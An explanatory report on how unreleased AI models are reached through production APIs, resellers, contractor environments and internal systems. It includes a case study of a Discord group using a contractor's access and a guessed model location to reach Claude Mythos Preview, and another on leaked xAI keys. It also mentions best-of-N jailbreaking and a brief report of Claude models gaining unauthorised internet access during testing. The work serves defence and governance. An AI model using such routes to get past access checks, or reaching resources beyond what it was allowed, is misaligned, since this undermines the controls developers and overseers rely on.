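# Who Can Reach an Unreleased AI Model: Production APIs and Other Access Paths

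## What an access path is and what a production API checks

AI companies keep some models for their own staff and offer others only to customers they have approved individually. An access path is a way to send requests to a model or obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The best-documented path is the production API, the programming interface a company offers its customers, with standard identity checks, filters, usage limits and logs. People may also be able to reach the same model through a chat app, a cloud reseller, a contractor's computers, an outside tester's account or a tool that only employees use.

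Each path has its own checks, so a company can enforce a limit on one path but not another. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and Fable adds safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. What a user can get from that model therefore depends on which product they can reach.

### Querying a model and holding its weights

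Querying a model means sending text to a server and getting text back, while the model stays on machines that the developer or its reseller controls. Anyone who has the weights can instead run the model on any large enough computer without the developer's knowledge.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer hosting a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. None of this works on a downloaded copy, which the holder can also retrain cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with public weights, for under $200 of computing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that developers cannot recall weights once others have them. Both papers concern weights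 that a developer publishes on purpose, but the same would be true of a stolen copy, which is why companies protect weight storage separately (Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is one example).

Hosting a model does not give the provider complete control either. Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model through an API, and Toh and Jain cite a team that removed a closed model's protections this way. With a hosted model, though, the provider can detect such an attempt and cut the customer off.

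Structured access means letting people use some of a model's abilities without giving them a copy of the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, was writing amid a debate on "publication norms", in which AI researchers asked which code and models they should publish and which they should hold back. He thought the question was too narrow because it left out this option. His cautionary example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use. Shevlane's early example of structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page and an API.

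He split the necessary controls into two kinds. Controls on use govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access, for instance by vetting applicants. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the controls on use.

### Two meanings of "unreleased"

An unreleased model may be available only inside the company that developed it, or also to a few selected outsiders. Definitions of internal deployment differ on how much outside access they allow. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts a system as internally deployed when only the organisation that built it has access. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects other definitions, including Meta's, which covers models available only to Meta personnel, and one by Acharya and Delaney that allows access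 for "a few external experts". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal models by the privileged work they do, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure. It does not require exclusive access, because a model can perform safety-critical work inside a company while outside customers also use it.

The broad sense of "unreleased" is more useful for questions of access. Giving the first outsider an account adds a new credential and a new place it could be stolen from, whatever the company calls the arrangement. An unreleased model is therefore one that its developer runs but has not offered to the public, whether or not selected outsiders may use it. A restricted model is one that the developer offers only to approved people or organisations. A model can be both at once, and its status can change.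 For example, Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model widely inside the company late in its development, before any outsider had access.

### One request through a production API

Suppose a programmer at a customer company writes an application that sends a question to a Claude or GPT model. The request goes to an endpoint, the network address where the service accepts requests. It contains the question, a credential, and a model identifier, the name of the model that should answer. The order of the steps below is schematic because the companies document the checks more fully than the order in which their servers run them.

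A production API first checks the customer's credential to establish who is making the request, a step called authentication. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the credential is either an API key, which is a secret string created in the customer's account, or a short-lived token that the customer's own systems obtain. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists a code for each kind of failure, and a malformed, revoked or expired key produces error 401.

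The service then ties the credential to an account. Permissions, limits and penalties all attach to this account. At Anthropic, a key belongs to an organisation, and each request runs in one of that organisation's workspaces. OpenAI has organisations and projects, and administrators can bundle permissions into roles that apply across the organisation or inside one project.

The next check is authorisation, which determines whether this caller may use this model by this route. A valid key only establishes identity, and Anthropic returns a separate error code, 403, when it recognises a key that lacks permission for the resource. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says of its specialist security models that "the model ID alone doesn't grant access." Approval under one tier of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for verified users, covers a particular person or service, organisation and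 project, model, and product surface. For GPT-6 Cyber, the customer must also register the network addresses its requests will come from.

The API then applies rate limits. Anthropic caps requests per minute, tokens (fragments of text) per minute and monthly spending, and says it does so to prevent misuse and manage capacity. As a safety measure, the caps mostly cause delay, since somebody who wants to try a forbidden question in a thousand wordings has to do it slowly or spread the attempts over many accounts.

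Then a classifier, a separate program that sorts text by risk, examines the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the areas in which its classifiers can decline requests: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other harms. The customer receives a normal response marked as a refusal and can have the same request sent to another Claude model. The classifiers can also decline harmless requests. Anthropic charges for early refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, but only in categories where it measures few false alarms.

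If the request passes, the model reads it and may still refuse. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and this learned behavior is stored in the weights. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and separately describes classifiers that send risky traffic to an older model with weaker cyber skills. Anthropic also distinguishes the model's own refusals from classifier interventions in a billing guide, although the customer sees the same "refusal" marker in both cases.

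A filter can also stop an answer while the model is generating it. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes do this, and the company tells customers to discard the partial response.

The API then logs the request. Every Anthropic response carries a unique request ID so that staff can trace it later. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. This is called zero data retention, and customers such as law firms and hospitals may need it for confidentiality.

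That arrangement reduces safety, because some attacks are invisible in any single request. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and outputs for Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, though some eligible organisations may still use Fable without retention. Staff can read the content only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each reading. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) conceded that the company's existing checks under zero retention judged each interaction individually. It previewed a different approach from Anthropic's, in which software looks for patterns across related interactions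 without showing the text to OpenAI's staff.

Later review can lead to a loss of access. OpenAI said that with GPT-5, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to the model if it continues past a deadline, usually seven days. For its cyber safeguards, OpenAI asks customers to attach an identifier to each of their end users. Without these identifiers, a whole organisation can lose access because of one user's misuse.

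Of these steps, only the trained refusal is part of the model. The credential check, permission, limits, classifiers, log and review are all part of the access path. The protections that apply while a model is in use (the classifiers, rate limits, logging and misuse monitoring) are called serving safeguards. Anthropic showed that these can be separated from a model when it launched Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers and Claude Mythos 5 without them. Trained refusals can be missing too, since companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request.

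### The other routes, and what they keep

Consumer apps let people who do not write programs use a model by signing in with an account instead of an API key. Filters still run in these apps. OpenAI asks anyone reporting a mistaken block to say whether it happened in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the API, and it warns API customers that their safeguards differ from those in Codex. Logging may be heavier in an app than in the API. Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs on its consumer plans, whereas a business customer might have negotiated zero retention.

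Cloud resellers let companies buy AI through a provider they already use. Two products from Amazon Web Services (AWS) offer models under the same names but differ in who runs them. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model and AWS handles sign-on and billing. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS also runs the model. It copies the software of the model's developer into accounts that the developer cannot access, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. Claude Platform on AWS accepts neither keys from Anthropic's own console nor Bedrock keys, according to AWS's *Authentication*.

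Logging rules on Bedrock depend on whose model the customer calls. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 is stored for up to 30 days, though some eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier flags, whereas OpenAI's own API logs all use by default. AWS does not pass the stored text to the models' developers. If a customer split an attack between Bedrock and a developer's own API, each company would therefore have only part of the evidence, which might not look alarming on its own.

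Partner previews give chosen customers a model before or instead of a public launch. The company often tightens identity checks and deliberately loosens filters for them. For example, OpenAI's invitation-only programme for security researchers offers models that are more capable at cyber work or more permissive.

Contractors need access when a company hires them to test a model, label its outputs or build software around it. They often work in a vendor environment, meaning computer systems that the company sets up for them or shares with them. Novita AI, which sells access to models, advises customers to restrict any key they share with a contractor to the agreed models, which suggests that a shared key may otherwise give access to more. Little about this route is public, and the leading developers have largely not disclosed which filters and logs they run in vendor environments.

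Ordinary safeguards get in the way of evaluators, the outsiders who test a model for dangerous abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that filters can hide what a model can do and that rate limits can leave too few samples for a statistically sound result. A developer may therefore switch off the classifiers for an evaluator or supply a helpful-only version. To compensate, the paper recommends controls common in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the job requires, and a record of everything the evaluator does.

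A staging system is a copy of the production service where engineers try out a new model before customers see it. It is useful only if it resembles the production service, but engineers also need freedom to change it. AI companies have not made public how closely their staging systems reproduce the production checks.

Internal research systems serve the company's own staff. Kwon and Casper say these systems have fewer safeguards and may let staff use helpful-only models, rewrite the standing instructions that steer a model, or let a model change code and start training runs. The reasoning is that employees are known people on company machines. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the idea of weaker internal safeguards speculative because outsiders have so little insight. That caution is fair as to extent, because although developers are known to use helpful-only models, there is little documentation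 of how many employees can reach them or who monitors their use.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They also ask developers to disclose roughly how many employees have access to unreleased models, whether access comes in tiers, which safeguards apply and how they have tested those safeguards. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not specify what they must disclose about internal deployments.

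Weight storage exists because servers have to load the model from somewhere. No request passes through it, so no classifier or rate limit applies, and the only protection is to restrict which people and systems can read the files. Resale through a service like Bedrock adds more places that need this restriction.

### Counting what a permission rule allows

A hypothetical company shows what authorisation adds to authentication. It has three accounts, belonging to an ordinary customer, an approved partner and a staff researcher, and three models, one public, one restricted and one unreleased. All three models run behind both the production API and an internal research system, and both routes recognise all three accounts' keys.

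Under the rule "any valid key may call any running model", the company allows all 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The ordinary customer can therefore call the unreleased model on the internal system without forging anything, even though authentication works perfectly.

Now the company changes to a deny-by-default rule, under which the system refuses every request unless a list names that account, that model and that route together. The company makes these entries:

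| Account | Public model | Restricted model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Production API | None | None |
| Partner | Production API | Production API | None |
| Staff researcher | Production API | Internal system | Internal system |

The list allows six combinations and refuses the other 12. All three conditions matter. If the system checks account and model but not route, the six permitted account-model pairs work on both routes, so it allows 12 combinations. The customer can then use the public model through the internal system, perhaps without its filters. If the system checks account and route but not model, it also allows 12, and the customer can call the unreleased model through the production API by naming it. If it checks model and route but not account, it again allows 12, and the customer can use the restricted model.

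When the company starts running a fourth model, the first rule immediately allows six more combinations, for a total of 24, without anybody having decided to grant them. The second rule still allows only six until somebody adds an entry. OpenAI's *Admin APIs* offers customers a similar choice within their own projects. An allowlist permits only the models on it, while a denylist blocks the models on it and permits any others available to the organisation, including ones added later.

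A stolen key also does less damage under the list. Under the first rule, any key opens six combinations. Under the list, the customer's key opens one, the partner's two and the researcher's three. A thief still gets the owner's access, so someone who steals the partner's key can still reach the restricted model. The list also has to be kept up to date. If the partner's contract ends and nobody deletes its entries, the partner's key will keep working.

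## Claude Mythos Preview reached through a contractor's environment, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at attacking software to offer to the public. It gave about fifty organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a few people without approval started using the model the same day. One of them did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and already had permission to use some of the company's systems.

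### The intended restriction

Anthropic shared the model for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners. Most are technology or security companies, such as Microsoft, Apple, Google and CrowdStrike, but they also include the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it let open-source maintainers apply. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Only approved customers could call the model, but they did so through ordinary commercial channels, either Anthropic's own API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

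The terms also restricted partners to cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor three kinds of requests: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; riskier work with some legitimate uses, such as developing an exploit (a working attack on a flaw); and common tasks with some potential for harm, such as looking for flaws. It blocked none of them, because defenders needed the model for much of the same work, but it planned to block the worst requests in later models for the general public. So Anthropic relied mainly on its choice of customers to prevent cyber misuse of Mythos Preview, while for biological weapons it kept real-time classifier guards on the model.

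The caution was a response to what the model had done in testing. Anthropic's staff had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about this ability to combine flaws into a complete attack.

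Outside testers also found a large improvement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports significant gains on multi-step simulated attacks. In another outside test, summarised in Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview became the first frontier model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert over ten hours. But the simulation had no active defenders, and the model failed on a second network that imitated industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs.

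Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the company to hold the model back, and the company made that decision separately. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

The Glasswing partners were not the only outsiders involved with Anthropic's unreleased models. Government organisations and research groups such as METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before the launch. Anthropic also hires people through data-work platforms to compare its models' answers, evaluate their safety and try to make them misbehave, though the system card does not specify which of these people used Mythos Preview. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, drawing on the news agency AFP, reports that a small number of outside vendors help Anthropic with model development. As far as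 the reports show, the contractor in Bloomberg's story came from among these hired workers and vendors, not from a Glasswing partner.

### What Bloomberg reported

Anthropic had already had leaks that spring. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that Fortune first learned of the model because Anthropic had left details about it in a publicly accessible database. On 2 April, Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to the company's chief executive about leaks of its source code and his fear that hackers would use the coming Mythos model, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026).

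The group had help from a leak at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training data and works with several leading developers. Intruders had breached Mercor, and the leaked material showed the format Anthropic used for the online locations of its models. Hart (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, points out that the Mercor breach was known before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview.

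Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, two weeks after the launch. Its main source, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, had also taken part in the unauthorized access. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces the central passages, in which this person describes having worked for an Anthropic contractor and having used that access to reach the model.

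The group met in a private Discord chat channel. Its members looked for news of unreleased models, partly with bots that searched unsecured websites for details that Anthropic and other developers had posted. The contractor had permission to use Anthropic models, and software for evaluating them, through a company that Bloomberg left unnamed for security reasons. The group used this permission and the naming details from the Mercor breach to make an educated guess about where Mythos Preview was.

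Once they had access, the group's members used the model regularly. The source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage, and had sent no cybersecurity prompts. Members preferred tasks such as building simple websites, to try to avoid detection by Anthropic. The source also said that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Bloomberg reported that the group still had access when the story came out.

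Bloomberg saw evidence for part of this account, including documentation and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day, but much weaker evidence of what its members had typed during the previous two weeks. The public's only source for that, and for the claim that nobody tried anything dangerous, is a person with an obvious interest in seeming harmless.

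### What Anthropic confirmed

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, Anthropic said on 22 April that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its third-party vendor environments. The company said it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or of any effect on its own systems.

In that statement, Anthropic named the route but did not say whether the access began on 7 April, how many people were involved, whether the Mercor leak played a part, whether the group had reached other models, or what its logs showed about the group's prompts. devtake's *A Discord group guessed Anthropic's URL pattern and walked into Claude Mythos* (2026) carries an update saying that Anthropic had publicly confirmed the access, but the quoted statement confirms only an investigation.

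Most of the other coverage is based on Bloomberg's reporting, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. For example, Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* warns that the breach may have exposed several proprietary models, but this claim comes from the same anonymous source. Some articles also changed the story. The full headline of Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* says the group entered through "Mercor's Backdoor", whereas in Bloomberg's account the naming details came from Mercor and the working access came through the unnamed company.

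By early December 2026, neither Anthropic, Congress nor a regulator appeared to have published findings on the April access. Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic in August, in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, but about other events, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the internet during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, likewise presents its changes as a response to incidents that came to light in July and August. Any analysis of the April case therefore has to start from Bloomberg's account and treat it as probable.

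### An address or a name

Accounts differ on how the group located the model. Bloomberg's source mentioned only its "online location". The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) took this to mean a web address. Shane Fry, chief technology officer of the security company RunSafe, told eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users reportedly got in "by just changing a model name." Fry was commenting on press reports, and nothing suggests he had inside knowledge.

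In the first version, the group guessed an endpoint, and a server the contractor was not authorized to use accepted the contractor's credential. In the second, they guessed a model identifier, and a server the contractor was authorized to use passed the request to a model outside the contractor's job. An engineer repairing the system would need to know which happened. The difference matters less for judging the controls, because in both versions the system did not check whether this account was allowed to use this model. The hypothetical company in the previous section had the same gap, because its rule checked the account and the route but not the model.

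Perhaps the system did check, but somebody had given the contractor's account permission for every model in the environment. The software would then have worked as configured, and the mistake would be in the permission list. Bloomberg describes the contractor's rights too generally to show which happened.

### Which controls failed

Authentication seems to have worked, at least in the narrow sense that the contractor's access was genuine and came with the job. An insider used their own access for something it was not meant for, which identity checks cannot prevent. This differs from a leaked key, such as the xAI keys on GitHub that gave access to unreleased Grok models in 2025, where a credential ended up with strangers.

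How the other members connected is less clear. They may have shared the contractor's login, or the contractor may have entered prompts for them. If they shared the login, the system could identify the account but not the person using it. Companies can make sharing harder by tying a login to a physical security key or to a computer they manage, but an insider can still run prompts for friends.

The larger failure was the scope of the permission. Someone evaluating a particular model needs access only to that model, usually for a limited time. If the contractor could really open many unreleased models, access was tied to the environment rather than the task. Anthropic may have had good reasons to give a vendor access to Mythos Preview, since outside testing was part of its development. Those reasons would justify access only for the people assigned to test it, not for everyone who could log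 in to the same system.

Anthropic had a list of who could use the model, but the list applied to the commercial route. The safest place for such a check is the service that runs the model, because every request ends up there, whichever login page or contractor's tool it came from. If each environment has its own check, anyone who can get past the weakest one can reach the model, and engineers have to remember to update every check whenever a new model arrives.

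The contractor then needed only the model's location. A secret location can be a useful extra obstacle, but it is a poor substitute for checking permission. Everyone who legitimately uses the model has to know where it is, so its address or name appears in instructions, configuration files and the records of suppliers like Mercor. To stop one person from using that address or name, the company has to change it for everyone. Companies also name things by a pattern so that their own engineers can find them, and anyone who has seen several names can often work out the next.

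A model's name is much easier to guess than a random key. Suppose, for illustration, that a naming convention leaves 5,000 plausible names for a new model. A program that tries one name a second would get through all of them in under an hour and a half. Any convention that people can remember will leave a similarly small number, and the group may have needed very few attempts. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so guessing it is hopeless. The company can also give each user a different key and cancel any one of them.

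The Mercor leak therefore mattered only because access was not properly checked. With a proper check, the contractor could have known Mythos Preview's exact location and still been refused. Hart argues that Anthropic should have prepared for someone to guess the location once it knew that its information had leaked. Renaming the models would have helped for a while, but the next leak could have revealed the new names. Checking every vendor account's permissions would have been the better response.

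Tymoteusz, a commenter on a forum about AI and rationality, wrote in *Tymoteusz's shortform* that the mistake resembled the earlier exposure of unpublished blog posts about Mythos. In both cases, Anthropic appears to have relied on people not looking in the right place. However, anyone on the internet could open the database containing the drafts, while reaching the model still required a contractor's access.

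Anthropic discovered the unauthorised access late. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model for two weeks and still had access. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", which suggests that the company learned of the access from the journalist. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, so it should be able to stop unauthorised use, particularly when so few people are supposed to have access.

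The classifiers in the system card would not have helped much, because they look for dangerous content and the group was asking for simple websites. A contractor's account calling a model outside its assignment is a warning sign whatever the prompt, and an alert for such calls could have gone off on the first day. That alert would have required a record of which models each account was supposed to use, so the lack of narrow permissions may also have made the misuse harder to detect. Anthropic has not published which classifiers and logs it ran in the vendor environment, or whether anyone reviewed them.

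### Why nobody had to break into Anthropic

In Bloomberg's account, every step took place in systems that Anthropic or its suppliers had deliberately opened to outsiders. The contractor was allowed into the environment, which could send requests to the model because it existed to evaluate models. A request from the group would have looked like any other vendor request. Nobody needed to defeat Anthropic's network defences, take over an employee's account or copy the weights.

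The group could send prompts and keep the answers, but nothing in the reports suggests that it obtained a copy of the model. This limited the harm in one respect, because Anthropic could end the access by closing the account or the route, which would have been impossible with stolen weights.

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of what people could do with it, and the group was using it. This kind of misuse would be expected to leave Anthropic's core network intact, so the company's assurance about its own systems is less comforting than it sounds.

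Responsibility depends partly on who ran the environment. The Next Web describes a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of a vendor with access credentials, and calls the incident "a vendor security failure as much as a model governance failure." Daily Sabah describes a computer system reserved for Anthropic's external vendors, which sounds more like one Anthropic ran itself. If Anthropic ran it, Anthropic was responsible for the missing check. If a vendor ran it, the vendor shares the blame, but Anthropic still chose which of its models would answer requests from there.

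### An ordinary supplier failure?

Several security specialists considered the incident ordinary. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from a security research and advisory firm, treats it as a case of well-known techniques and persistent risk from vendors and contractors. Olejnik called it an "entirely imaginable" failure of a kind the industry has dealt with for 20 years. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Hart that no company is completely secure and that people are often the weakest link. On this reading, a curious contractor misused an account, a few people made websites, and the company should tighten its permissions.

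Excessive permissions and guessable locations are old problems with old remedies, which makes the lapse harder to excuse. Anthropic had weeks of internal experience with the model, had publicly explained how dangerous it could be, and could have known from the Mercor breach that outsiders had learned something about its naming. A supplier failure like this was one of the first things Anthropic should have planned for.

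The claim that there was little harm is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. No outlet has linked the group to an attack, and people planning one would have had little reason to give a journalist a demonstration. But the members avoided cybersecurity prompts partly so that Anthropic would not notice them, so their avoidance doesn't show that they had no interest in such prompts. Anthropic's logs could probably show whether the group did any harm, if the vendor environment kept full logs, but the company has published no review of them.

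The public knows about this group because one of its members talked to Bloomberg. A quieter group with the same access would not have been exposed this way, so the known group's good behaviour is weak evidence about any others. Hart notes that discovery by a reporter raises the question of whether the incident was isolated. Hüsch adds that many actors, some with a great deal of money, would want a model like this, though that does not show that any of them got in.

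### Does it discredit restricted release?

Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) questions more broadly whether the limited rollout was effective at all. Its headline makes an embarrassing comparison, since CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. If hobbyists get a model before some of the defenders who need it, the restriction has hindered the wrong people.

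David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. If each person with access independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, with 50 people, and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, with 2,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and real leaks are not independent, but some unauthorised use is likely in any programme that admits dozens of large companies.

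Lindner went further and said that if a random online forum could get in, the model had "already been breached by China." He offered no evidence of Chinese access to support this opinion. His reasoning has some merit, because a state could bribe a contractor or steal a login. But the group got in through a member who had legitimate access, and even a better-funded outsider would have had to obtain such access first.

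The leak did not necessarily defeat the purpose of the restriction. Anthropic presented Glasswing as a head start for defenders, and a head start can survive a small leak. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. Mozilla said in April that it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and by June Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in all. Anthropic said that checking and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Still, the partners did a good deal of work that they could not have done without access, while the general public, including most criminals, had no authorised way to use the model.

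A small leak can also do a lot of damage, because one competent attacker with two weeks of unnoticed access might find and use flaws that the defenders had not yet addressed. The number of unauthorised users therefore matters less than what they can do before the company notices. The April case looks bad by that measure, because the group seems to have gone unnoticed until a reporter asked about it.

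No report traces the access to a Glasswing organisation, so the incident is not evidence that the vetting of partners either failed or worked. It does undermine the idea that Anthropic could know who was using Mythos Preview by deciding which customers to approve. The Next Web judged that the access undermines the logic of the restricted rollout "without entirely defeating it", which fits the known facts better than either of the stronger readings.

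In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. The announcement did not mention the April incident or the contractors who work on Anthropic's models. In October, Anthropic announced that existing members would move into one of three tiers of a wider verification programme.

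## xAI keys on GitHub that opened unreleased Grok models, 2025

Twice in 2025, somebody who held an API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uploaded it to a public repository, or project folder, on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Anyone could copy the keys, which gave access to dozens of models, including some that xAI had not released. Nobody needed an insider's help to use them, whereas the group that reached Mythos Preview the next year depended on a contractor's legitimate access.

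### A staff key, March to May 2025

GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials and scans new code on GitHub. It says its software found an xAI key on 2 March 2025, in a type of settings file that often contains passwords. The software automatically emailed a warning to the person who had uploaded the file. That person had an xAI email address, but nobody at GitGuardian looked further because the system was sending hundreds of similar warnings at the time. It is not known whether the employee read the email.

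About two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found the key independently and posted about it on LinkedIn. GitGuardian then checked the key and found that it still worked. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported on 1 May that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on specialised data.)

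The account could use public Grok models, what looked like an unreleased Grok 2.5 and a research version of it, and private models built for particular jobs. One private model was named "tweet-rejector", and another had SpaceX in its name. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told Krebs that some models seemed to have been fine-tuned on data from SpaceX and others on data from Tesla. GitGuardian stopped investigating there and acknowledged that it could only speculate about the training data. Caturegli thought the models might reveal details of internal projects, but he saw no indication that the key gave access to government or user data.

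GitGuardian had trouble finding anyone at xAI to tell about the key. The company's website lacked the standard file listing where to report security problems. The equivalent file for X, Musk's social network, had expired in January 2024 and pointed to a bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws. After a few hours, on the morning of 30 April, GitGuardian wrote to a general safety address. Twelve hours later, xAI asked it to resubmit the report through the bug bounty programme. Within a few more hours, the repository was gone and the key no longer worked, but nobody told GitGuardian.

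xAI therefore acted within about a day of receiving the report. By then the key had been public for at least 59 days, and for nearly all of that time the only known warning was an email to the employee who had made the mistake.

### Marko Elez's key, July 2025

On 13 July 2025, Marko Elez uploaded a script containing another xAI key. Elez worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project that Musk had led. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the next day that GitGuardian had flagged the key first and that Caturegli found it could reach at least 52 models. The repository disappeared shortly after Caturegli emailed Elez.

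It is unclear how many of the 52 models were unreleased. CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* says all of them were in development, while Krebs describes them only as models that xAI used. The newest, grok-4-0709, was a version of Grok 4, which xAI had launched publicly a few days earlier.

Neither article explains why a government employee had such a key. Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies. If the key dated from one of those jobs, xAI should have cancelled it when he left. Krebs's July article also attributes the March leak to "another DOGE employee", although his May article says the key belonged to a member of xAI's technical staff. The xAI email address supports the May version.

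Caturegli told Krebs that Elez's key still worked after the repository was deleted. The Tom's Guide article *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* also reported that xAI had not disabled the key or issued a statement. No later report appears to confirm that xAI revoked it. Deleting the repository made the key harder to find, but anyone who had already copied it could keep using it until xAI revoked it.

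### An official address and the wrong caller

Both leaked keys were for xAI's ordinary API, not a secret server. GitGuardian told xAI that the March key let anyone use the API "with the identity of the user". xAI's *Accounts and Authorization* explains that its API keys are bearer tokens, so the server accepts them from anyone who presents them. Each key belongs to a team and is linked to the user who created it. A stranger's request would therefore have carried a genuine key and named a model that the account had permission to use.

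Those permissions made the leaks dangerous. A key leaked by an ordinary customer would have let a stranger use xAI's public models at the customer's expense. The staff account also gave access to dozens of private models through the same API. In the hypothetical company described earlier, a stranger with the staff researcher's key would still have needed a way into the internal system, but xAI does not seem to have had this second barrier.

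An official address therefore doesn't prove that access is authorised. The answers come from the company's own servers, but somebody who buys a cheap key online may be using the real Grok with permission that xAI gave to another person. xAI can't identify intruders by the address either, because an employee and a stranger with the employee's key send requests to the same one. It would have to check where the request came from and whether that employee normally used that model.

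### What would have limited the damage

An expiry date would have helped with the March key even if the employee never saw the warning. A one-hour token would probably have expired before Caturegli or anyone else found it, whereas the real key worked for more than 1,400 hours. Longer lifetimes help much less. If a company replaces its keys every 90 days, a key that leaks at a random moment has 45 days left on average.

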